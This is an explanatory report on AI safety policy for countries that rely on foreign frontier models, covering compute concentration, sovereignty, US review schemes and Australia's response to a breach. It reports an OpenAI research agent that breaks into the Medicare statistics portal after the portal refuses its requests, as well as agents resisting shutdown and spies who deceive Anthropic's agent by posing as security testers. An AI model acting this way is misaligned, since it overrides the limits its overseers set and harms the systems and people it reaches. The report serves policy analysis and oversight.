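# National AI safety policy in countries that depend on foreign frontier AI

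## What are frontier AI models, and which countries build and test them?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same general-purpose model can write software and translate a contract, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did one job each. American companies make the best-known frontier models: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models (used in ChatGPT), Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Their closest rivals are Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Nearly all other countries are customers of these companies. Their hospitals, banks and ministries may come to rely on a frontier model, and their governments have to judge whether that is safe, even though the people who built the model and the officials with power over them are abroad.

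The frontier moves every few months, which makes it hard to define in law, so legislators have looked for something they can measure. California and the European Union both use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk".

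### Training a model and reaching one

Developers train a model by processing huge amounts of text and other data on thousands of specialised chips (GPUs, mostly from the American company Nvidia) for weeks or months. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers.

A South Korean consortium under SK Telecom used an estimated 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train its model A.X K1, with government support. That is about a fiftieth of California's threshold of 10²⁶. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports in its project list that the training used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days and some 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model has 33 billion parameters active at any one time, and the estimate follows a common rule of thumb of six operations per active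 parameter per token.

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which would take the largest runs past a billion dollars by 2027. It puts the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips at three to five billion dollars and its power supply at 130 to 180 megawatts, though these figures rely on a consultancy's estimates and are best read as orders of magnitude. Research staff are also a large expense, and there are few to hire. But any fixed level of capability quickly gets cheaper to reach, because better algorithms halve the compute required roughly every eight months. A determined government can therefore probably build something like an earlier year's frontier model, though the frontier will have advanced by the time it finishes.

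Running a finished model also takes chips, and a lot of them if millions of people use it. But the location of the model's parameters (the "weights") matters more to a foreign user. The developers of most American frontier models keep the weights on their own servers or a cloud company's. A customer in Nairobi or Berlin sends a request over the internet, through a web page or a programming interface, and gets an answer back without ever holding the model. The developer can alter the model or switch it off, and a government with authority over the developer can order it to do so, as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

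Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy that nobody can withdraw. The largest recent example is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

### How concentrated is the industry?

Writers in 2026 often say that 90 per cent of the world's frontier computing power is in the United States and China. CNAS uses this figure, and Woodward and Rogoyski take it from CNAS. *Capability club*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) in early 2026, gives about the same figure for supercomputing capacity.

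The CNAS figure comes from a count for May 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. That count gave the United States about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China 15 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, dated 27 October 2026, which uses customs records to work out where AI chips ended up. It estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, for a combined share of about 82 per cent.

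One estimate covers large clusters that Epoch could identify and the other follows chips through trade data, so the difference between them should not be read as the rest of the world catching up. China's share is the least certain part of both. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's cluster figures for China as a lower bound because so little is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million top-end chips (measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents) into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate would be about a third of all the compute China has. "Between 80 and 90 per cent, most of it American" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

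Those figures are based on where the machines are located. The American share is also very large when measured by ownership. Epoch AI estimated that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. A data centre in a third country may well belong to one of these companies.

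CNAS looked at a public leaderboard on 30 July 2026 and found that companies from the two countries had developed "virtually all" of the top-ranked models. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the index's April 2026 edition, attribute all of the top fifty to the two countries. ECFR uses a looser count, in which the two countries released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024 and the rest of the world released 13. But models on a list of notable models don't necessarily compete with the best. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), which reviews government-backed projects up to the middle of 2026, found that every national model trained from scratch lagged far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of them had fewer than 70 billion parameters, which is a fortieth of Kimi K3's size.

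### What a safety evaluation tests, and who does the testing

A safety evaluation measures what a model does, whereas auditors and certifiers check whether a company's claims about a model are true. Much of the testing concerns dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Testers also attack a model's safeguards (the training and filters that should make it refuse such requests) to see how hard they are to bypass. They also look for behaviour nobody asked for, such as an AI agent ignoring the limits of its task or resisting shutdown.

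In a July 2026 test described by Woodward and Rogoyski, British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capability, so the comparison is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could get those models to do. The British testers also recorded nineteen cases, in ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

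Developers do much of this testing themselves before they release a model. They have the most access to the model, but also the most to lose from a bad result. Some also let in outside evaluators, such as specialist companies, non-profit groups and academics, who can test only what the developer gives them access to.

Governments test frontier models through their own AI safety institutes. Britain launched the first at the time of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same week. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed in 2024, and the institutes set up an international network. In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026.

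An institute of this kind usually tests models but does not regulate them. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that almost none of the evaluation bodies they looked at had any power to act on their own findings.

### What is a middle power?

International-relations scholars have never agreed on a definition of "middle power". They tend to look at a state's material and military strength, its influence in its region and its conduct in international bodies. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. ECFR's list is typical and includes the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Chatham House, a London think tank, includes a wider range of countries, from Singapore, which ranked third in the world on a 2024 index of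 AI capacity, to Vietnam, which ranked 58th.

Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power by its relation to frontier developers rather than by its wealth. Such a jurisdiction hosts no frontier developer, but its market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models and what they have to prove. A jurisdiction counts as hosting no frontier developer if, as of 30 July 2026 and according to published outside estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They point out that a definition based on economic advancement would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

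This seems the better definition for safety policy, because a rich country and a poor one are in much the same position if neither can summon the people who train the model. But it produces some awkward cases.

France has Mistral AI, which trains and releases its own general-purpose models and, as Chatham House notes, promotes itself as a frontier company. Canada has Cohere. Schwab and colleagues place both companies below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and so count both countries as middle powers, but this classification rests on estimates and may not last. Epoch AI's 2025 list of computing clusters includes a one-gigawatt campus in France, planned for 2028, with Mistral as a user and perhaps 500,000 Nvidia chips. At the speed Epoch assigned to it, that cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a day at full capacity, or a few days in practice. France would then no longer be a middle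 power under the definition, even if the American companies had moved well ahead. A fixed threshold can't account for this, because being at the frontier depends on how much computing other developers have done.

The United Kingdom is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Gemini, has its headquarters in London, so Britain might count as a producer, but Google, a Californian company, owns it. Schwab and colleagues include the UK among their twenty middle powers, which makes sense if the question is who decides when a model is released and who may use it, because Google answers to the US government for those decisions. Still, British law applies to DeepMind's offices and staff, and Parliament could in principle impose duties on the research done there. France and Canada have no laboratory of that rank to regulate.

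### Sovereignty by degree and by layer

Governments that don't want to rely on foreign suppliers often say they want "sovereign AI", which can mean anything from buying from local companies to building everything domestically. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest asking which specific capabilities a state controls, at which layer, and at what cost. For safety policy, the relevant layers are data, compute, models, operation (who runs the model, and on whose servers), rules and testing.

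Countries can have some of these without the others. South Korea's A.X K1 was trained on American chips. Abu Dhabi has a sovereign cloud to keep government data inside the emirate, but Oracle operates it using Nvidia chips. The EU has the most developed rules for general-purpose models but builds hardly any of the leading ones. Even the United States lacks full control, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Chatham House concludes that middle powers cannot achieve complete autonomy and must instead choose where to specialise and where to depend on others.

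Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, put the idea into a formula. They score a country between 0 and 1 on data (D), compute (C), models (M) and norms (N, how far AI reflects local languages and values), and take a weighted sum:

S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N, where the weights add up to 1.

The weights are political choices. The scores for data (D), compute (C) and norms each follow the curve 1 − e^(−ax), where x is spending and a is how well the country turns money into capacity, so each extra dollar buys less than the one before. The model score follows the same curve and gets a bonus in proportion to D × C, up to a maximum of 1, because a country will struggle to control a model if it lacks either data or machines. That reasoning is sound, but the formula doesn't quite capture it, because the bonus is added to the score and a country with no compute could still get a near-perfect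 model score by spending enough.

Testing is not one of the four pillars, which is a serious omission for safety. Woodward and Rogoyski include independent testing in their list of what a state without frontier capability can attain, along with domestic computing infrastructure. The infrastructure protects the state if it loses access to a foreign model, and testing allows it to judge foreign models for itself.

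A country depends on others for access when it needs another state's or company's permission to use a model. It depends on others for assurance when it relies on another state or company to tell it what the model can do and how safe it is. Solving one problem can leave the other unsolved. A ministry that downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on its own servers needs nobody's permission, but unless it can test the model, it relies on Moonshot, or on the British and American testers, to know what it has installed. A government with an excellent testing institute may know a great deal about an American model and still suddenly lose access to it.

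## In what ways does a country depend on others for AI safety?

Officials writing a national AI safety policy need to know what a model can do, and they need test results from someone other than the company selling it. They also need some power to stop a release or attach conditions to it, prompt notice when something goes wrong, and capable models to defend their own networks. When the developer is abroad, officials depend on others for most of these things, and different parties may control different things.

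### Who holds what

The developer knows most about what a model can do because it has the weights, the training records, its own test results and the logs of how people and agents use the model. A foreign government can learn a fair amount about the model's everyday behaviour by buying an account and testing the released version. But the account doesn't give it access to models still in development or versions whose safeguards the developer has removed, both of which developers run internally.

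Independent testers need developers to give them access to their models, and among governments, mainly UK AISI and CAISI have it. Most other countries rely on what those two bodies publish. This is often good enough, but a government that only reads the summary can't choose what is tested. Open-weight models are an exception, because any country with the hardware and staff can test them.

The developer of a model, and ultimately the government of the country where the developer is based, controls whether the model is released. A middle power can ban the model on its own territory or keep it out of its ministries, but it can't prevent the release elsewhere. Its ban does little to stop a criminal abroad from using the model to attack its hospitals.

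Prompt notice of incidents is probably the hardest of the five for a country to provide for itself. If an AI agent breaks into a government server, the government may find traces of the intrusion, but the record of what the agent was doing and why is in the developer's logs. The government can improve its own monitoring and legally require companies to report incidents, but it still relies on them to look for incidents and describe them honestly.

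A developer and its government can each refuse foreign users access to a model, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026. A country that loses access can use older models, other companies' models or open-weight models run on local machines. Their value for defence depends on how far they lag behind the models attackers use.

### Weaponised interdependence

"Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the best-known account of how a central position in a global system gives a state power over others. Farrell and Newman observe that traffic in global networks gathers at a few hubs, because everyone prefers to use the hub that everyone else uses. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can cut others off from the hub (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through it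 (the "panopticon effect").

Their examples were financial messaging and internet infrastructure. Banks arrange cross-border payments through a messaging system called SWIFT. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from sanctions.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI and describe the June 2026 cut-off as a chokepoint closing. They mention only briefly that the hub here is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure behind them rather than a network, though this difference seems to matter more than they acknowledge.

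A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, so a rival system with better software but no members would be useless. But a ministry gets much the same value from a model whether or not anyone else uses it, so it can switch suppliers without persuading others to move too. It stays with a supplier because of the model's quality. The strength of the chokepoint therefore depends roughly on how much better the best model is than the best one the hub's government can't withdraw. This gap narrows when a company publishes a strong open-weight model and widens when the frontier advances. American developers have to keep spending billions of dollars to maintain their position, whereas SWIFT's changes slowly.

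Matching the hub, however, is much harder. When the United States kept the ability to deny other countries its GPS signal, Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect countries to respond to AI in the same way, since even allies never fully trust a promise of access. But a model that matches the frontier will be behind within months, whereas a navigation system that matches GPS will keep up for years. Switching to Chinese models only moves customers to a different hub. Beijing could restrict later models, though not the copies people have already downloaded.

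The panopticon effect describes the companies' position well. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations, and it linked the group to the Chinese state. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic could see across the whole campaign, which the individual targets could not. It is much less clear how far US agencies can or do draw on such records, so for states the panopticon effect is better described as a possibility than as an established practice.

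The theory also explains little about accidents, because Farrell and Newman were writing about states that use a hub on purpose. Unlike SWIFT, an AI developer's agents can break into computers by mistake.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on the 19th in Australia), OpenAI was using an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline that the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, drew from documents tabled in parliament. The agent then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures about Australia's public health insurance.

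The portal refused some of the agent's requests. The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed the server's files, and wrote a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Australian ministers also called the impact minor.

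OpenAI discovered the breach only because its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July, and it then reviewed billions of evaluation and training runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It used an address the agency keeps for security tips from the public, and staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office, the Australian AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach on 19 September.

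News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The first 54 days passed before OpenAI is known to have recorded the breach. For the next 29, OpenAI knew about it but Australia didn't, and the last nine passed inside the Australian government. A legal duty to notify would have shortened the 29-day delay, but it would not have directly shortened the first 54 days, which depended on how closely OpenAI watched its own agents.

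Australia was itself responsible for the nine days. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and a ministerial submission of 18 September stated that it had no regulatory implications. Services Australia had still not contacted the AI Safety Institute the next afternoon, when someone in the minister's office texted to ask whether it had. In 2024 the national auditor had found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

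OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before parliament's joint select committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted more facts before speaking to those affected. Staff had also treated the breach as a technical matter for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

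He admitted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

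The hearing also showed how little of this an outsider could check. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated GPUs, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable Australian cases. That may well be true, but Australia has no evidence for it beyond Anthropic's statement. Services Australia could at least compare OpenAI's account with the portal's logs.

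There was no clear duty to notify. Australia's general data-breach scheme, under the Privacy Act, requires organisations to report breaches of personal information they hold. It doesn't obviously cover a company whose agent gets into someone else's server without taking personal information. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran a rapid review of the affair, and its *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, included the notification requirements for AI firms and the adequacy of existing offences.

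It was also unclear whether the breach itself was illegal, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

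On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator, with legislation to come in 2027. The government published the recommendations but not the findings. The recommendations quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) are cautiously worded. The government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents and explore legal protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses. The Attorney-General's Department should consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that none of this creates a reporting duty or sets a start date. However, Albanese said national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would set out how companies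 must notify the government.

The proposed protections and the proposed offence could work against each other. Australia learned of the breach because OpenAI searched its own records, and a company that expects to be prosecuted for what it finds has a reason to search less thoroughly. The review's idea of protecting timely reports therefore seems sensible, provided the protection doesn't extend to companies that withhold what they know.

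The practical improvement so far has come from voluntary action by OpenAI, which now monitors training runs in real time. Kwon said this allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

### Unequal cyber defence

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. Attacks are getting cheaper. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a full attempt to attack a simulated company network with a public model cost about £65. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model from eighteen months earlier. A shortage of skilled hackers used to limit the number of attacks, but that limit is weakening.

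Defenders can use the same abilities. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only attackers had known about, and the developers patched it before anyone exploited it. But defenders need a model they can lawfully use, and a foreign government can cut off their access. Such restrictions will tend to hurt law-abiding defenders more than attackers, who can use open-weight models and may also get access to closed ones by deception. The spies whom Anthropic caught in 2025 got its agent to help them by presenting the work as defensive security testing.

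The attackers' models are better at some tasks than at others. British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty of the 41. The gap was smaller in the simulated company network described earlier, where the strongest closed models completed six or seven attacks in ten and Kimi K3 completed one in ten.

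These results complicate the argument. A country that loses access to closed models gives up an advantage, but it doesn't fall behind attackers who also have only open-weight models. It falls behind if attackers have better models, which they might get through deception or from a state. A government should probably plan for that, but it is a narrower danger than attackers having AI when the country has none.

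However, most successful intrusions don't require a frontier model, as Woodward and Rogoyski accept. The AI-assisted campaigns seen so far have relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Australia's Department of Home Affairs has told government bodies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The department pointed them to the Australian Signals Directorate's standard list of security measures.

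The Medicare breach supports that advice. The portal was an old system, and Kwon described the attack as not very sophisticated. In response, the minister responsible asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

Basic security may not be enough for long, though, because much of it consists of installing patches promptly, and the time available is shrinking. According to an annex to the Home Affairs advice, as summarised in Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*, exploit timelines are shrinking from days to hours. Someone also has to find a flaw before it can be patched. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Countries without access to the model also get the patches when software companies fix such flaws.

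Nobody abroad is likely to do the same for code that only one agency runs, such as an old statistics portal. But the flaws in such code are often simple, so an older or open-weight model may be good enough to check it. For now, losing the best models looks like a modest handicap for a country that maintains its systems well and a serious one for a country that doesn't. The handicap will grow if closed models get better at finding flaws that other tools can't.

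### Aircraft, medicines and software

Most countries build no airliners, invent few of the medicines they use and run their ministries on American software. Their citizens fly and take medicine without much worry, so it's reasonable to ask why relying on foreign AI should be different.

Depending on other countries for AI is in some respects like depending on them for aircraft or drugs. Two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make most of the world's large airliners, and producer states control exports of aircraft parts, so having few suppliers or facing export controls can't be the whole problem. Regulators approve some drugs on the strength of clinical trials without knowing exactly how they work, so it isn't decisive that nobody fully understands how a model arrives at its answers.

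These kinds of dependence are tolerable because the buyer's country has powers of its own. In March 2019, after the Boeing 737 MAX had its second fatal crash in five months, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the US regulator did. They knew about the crashes and controlled their own airspace. Similarly, a medicines regulator sees the trial data before a drug goes on sale and can order the drug off the market afterwards.

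Australia had no equivalent power over OpenAI's agent. OpenAI had not released the model anywhere, so no Australian regulator could refuse to approve it or order a recall. The comparison with aviation is weakest here, because an unfinished model on its developer's own machines can do harm in a country that has never bought it, while a prototype airliner in Seattle poses no danger to people in Australia.

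Users also have nothing left to use when a supplier withdraws a hosted model, whereas an airline that can't get parts can usually keep flying for a while, and a hospital has some supplies in stock. A developer can change a model after a government has tested it, while an aircraft maker needs approval for a significant change to a certified design.

Ordinary cloud software, which countries already import, has both of these weaknesses too. People should probably be about as worried about losing access to an American model as they are about running a tax office on an American cloud. AI agents add the risk that the software will take harmful steps that nobody instructed it to take.

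Governments could remove the remaining difference between aviation and AI. Under the international aviation system that grew out of the Chicago Convention of 1944, the country responsible for an aircraft's design passes safety information to the countries that fly it. AI has no comparable system, but aviation also began without one. PM&C's terms of reference mention Australia's work towards common global standards for reporting AI safety incidents, which would supply a small part of such a system.

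## How does the US government assess powerful AI systems, and what do other countries learn from it?

From October 2023 until January 2025, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest AI models to report to the US government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. A company that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how it protected the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. Biden also told the department to write a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their servers. Developers did not need permission to release a model, and other governments had no right to see the reports.

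The department had not finished the detailed rules when President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes federal policy since then as largely voluntary.

Testing was voluntary from the start. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for publishing results or cover the other frontier companies. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it CAISI. In May 2026 Google and Microsoft also agreed to give the government access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system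 for early government access*.

CAISI published some of its findings, including research on security flaws in open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An Indonesian ministry deciding whether to install DeepSeek could read the findings for free, though it had to allow for the US government's interest in finding fault with a Chinese rival.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides for

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, whose preview had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. The company at first gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. US officials were meanwhile drafting an order on government review of such models. An early draft would have made the review compulsory, and a later one gave the government 90 days with each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day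 government access to frontier models*. Trump called off a signing in May because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which made the review voluntary.

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model above a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model", but the order does not give a figure for that level or describe the tests.

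Section 3 also calls for a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together to make critical infrastructure more secure.

The 30 days in the order run up to the model's release to partners, although news reports often describe them as running up to the public release. If a developer planned to give a covered model to its partners on 1 March, the government could have it from 30 January. The public might get it in April or much later, because the order sets no limit on how long partners can have the model before the public does.

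On paper, the framework is not a licensing scheme, since nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company can't use it to demand a decision or partner status.

Sources differ on which agency does what. Tom's Hardware reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST are building the benchmark. The Congressional Research Service includes the Treasury in the framework but not in the benchmarking. The order itself divides the work as follows.

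| Task | Who leads | Whom they must consult | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking process and voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, NIST | 1 August |
| Setting the threshold for a covered model | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, director of CISA | 1 August |
| Clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | 2 July |
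| Helping public bodies and infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate" | CISA | White House budget office, National Security Adviser, National Cyber Director | 2 July |

NIST is therefore only a consultant on the tests, and the order doesn't mention CAISI. The NSA, which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has the deciding role. The order gives the NSA director the "determination" of the threshold but doesn't explicitly say who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), interprets the order as giving the director both jobs. This seems the natural reading, but the arrangements are in a framework that the White House has not published.

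### How the reviews have worked so far

The government began to influence releases before it had finished the framework. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI launched the model publicly the next day.

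A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it in Washington with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the White House had no plans to publish it. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), Stan writes that developers of open-source models were largely absent from the preview and argues that the secrecy favours the big companies that have read the rules.

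The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. In late August, the NSA's deputy director declined to name the companies taking part, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Most of the public information about participation comes from the companies. Altman, for instance, said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

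### What happened to CAISI

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could continue testing internally. Some people in the administration thought the order had handed CAISI's existing work to a new group.

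The pause drew objections from the president's own party. On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued that public findings support American competitiveness because they help American developers and researchers, and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

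CAISI had still not resumed by 8 November, when the Associated Press published *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI's search for other incidents like the Medicare breach costs more than $10 million every three weeks.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. One lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others expect the closer connection to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The Associated Press gives no example of an altered finding, so political interference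 is a risk but has not been shown. However, if CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders are unlikely to notice any interference.

The US government still publishes guidance. On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents get out of control during training or testing. These practices cover incidents in which an agent takes significant action that nobody told it to take and breaks the limits its operator set, as the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes. They include building ways to shut agents down quickly and assuming that agents will often find and exploit misconfigured systems. They also include notifying the government after an incident, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

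The Medicare breach would probably count as an incident under this definition. A foreign government can benefit from adopting the practices in its own contracts or regulations, but it won't learn from them how any particular model behaves.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies police themselves using internal controls and outside auditors. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and the company behind Grok. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

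On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some deadlines. By the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, CNA (2026) reported. By the same date the companies are to announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". The deadline for minimum internal standards is 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The accord remains nonbinding (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

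For other countries, the accord may matter more than the executive order, because its controls on unexpected access would apply to agents like the one that got into the Medicare portal. An auditor inside OpenAI in June might have noticed the breach sooner if the audit had covered training and internal research as well as released products. But the milestones that CNA lists include no duty to publish an audit or to warn a foreign government. The auditors will also depend on the companies, which choose them and can restrict what they see.

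### Is the review a licence in practice?

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the American lead in AI. There is a good case for the order. The NSA knows a great deal about how states break into computers, much of which it could never share with a civilian testing body. An executive order is also quick. This one gave agencies 60 days to produce a framework, whereas Australia's planned AI safety legislation won't arrive before 2027. If the agencies find flaws in widely used software before criminals do, users everywhere can install the patches.

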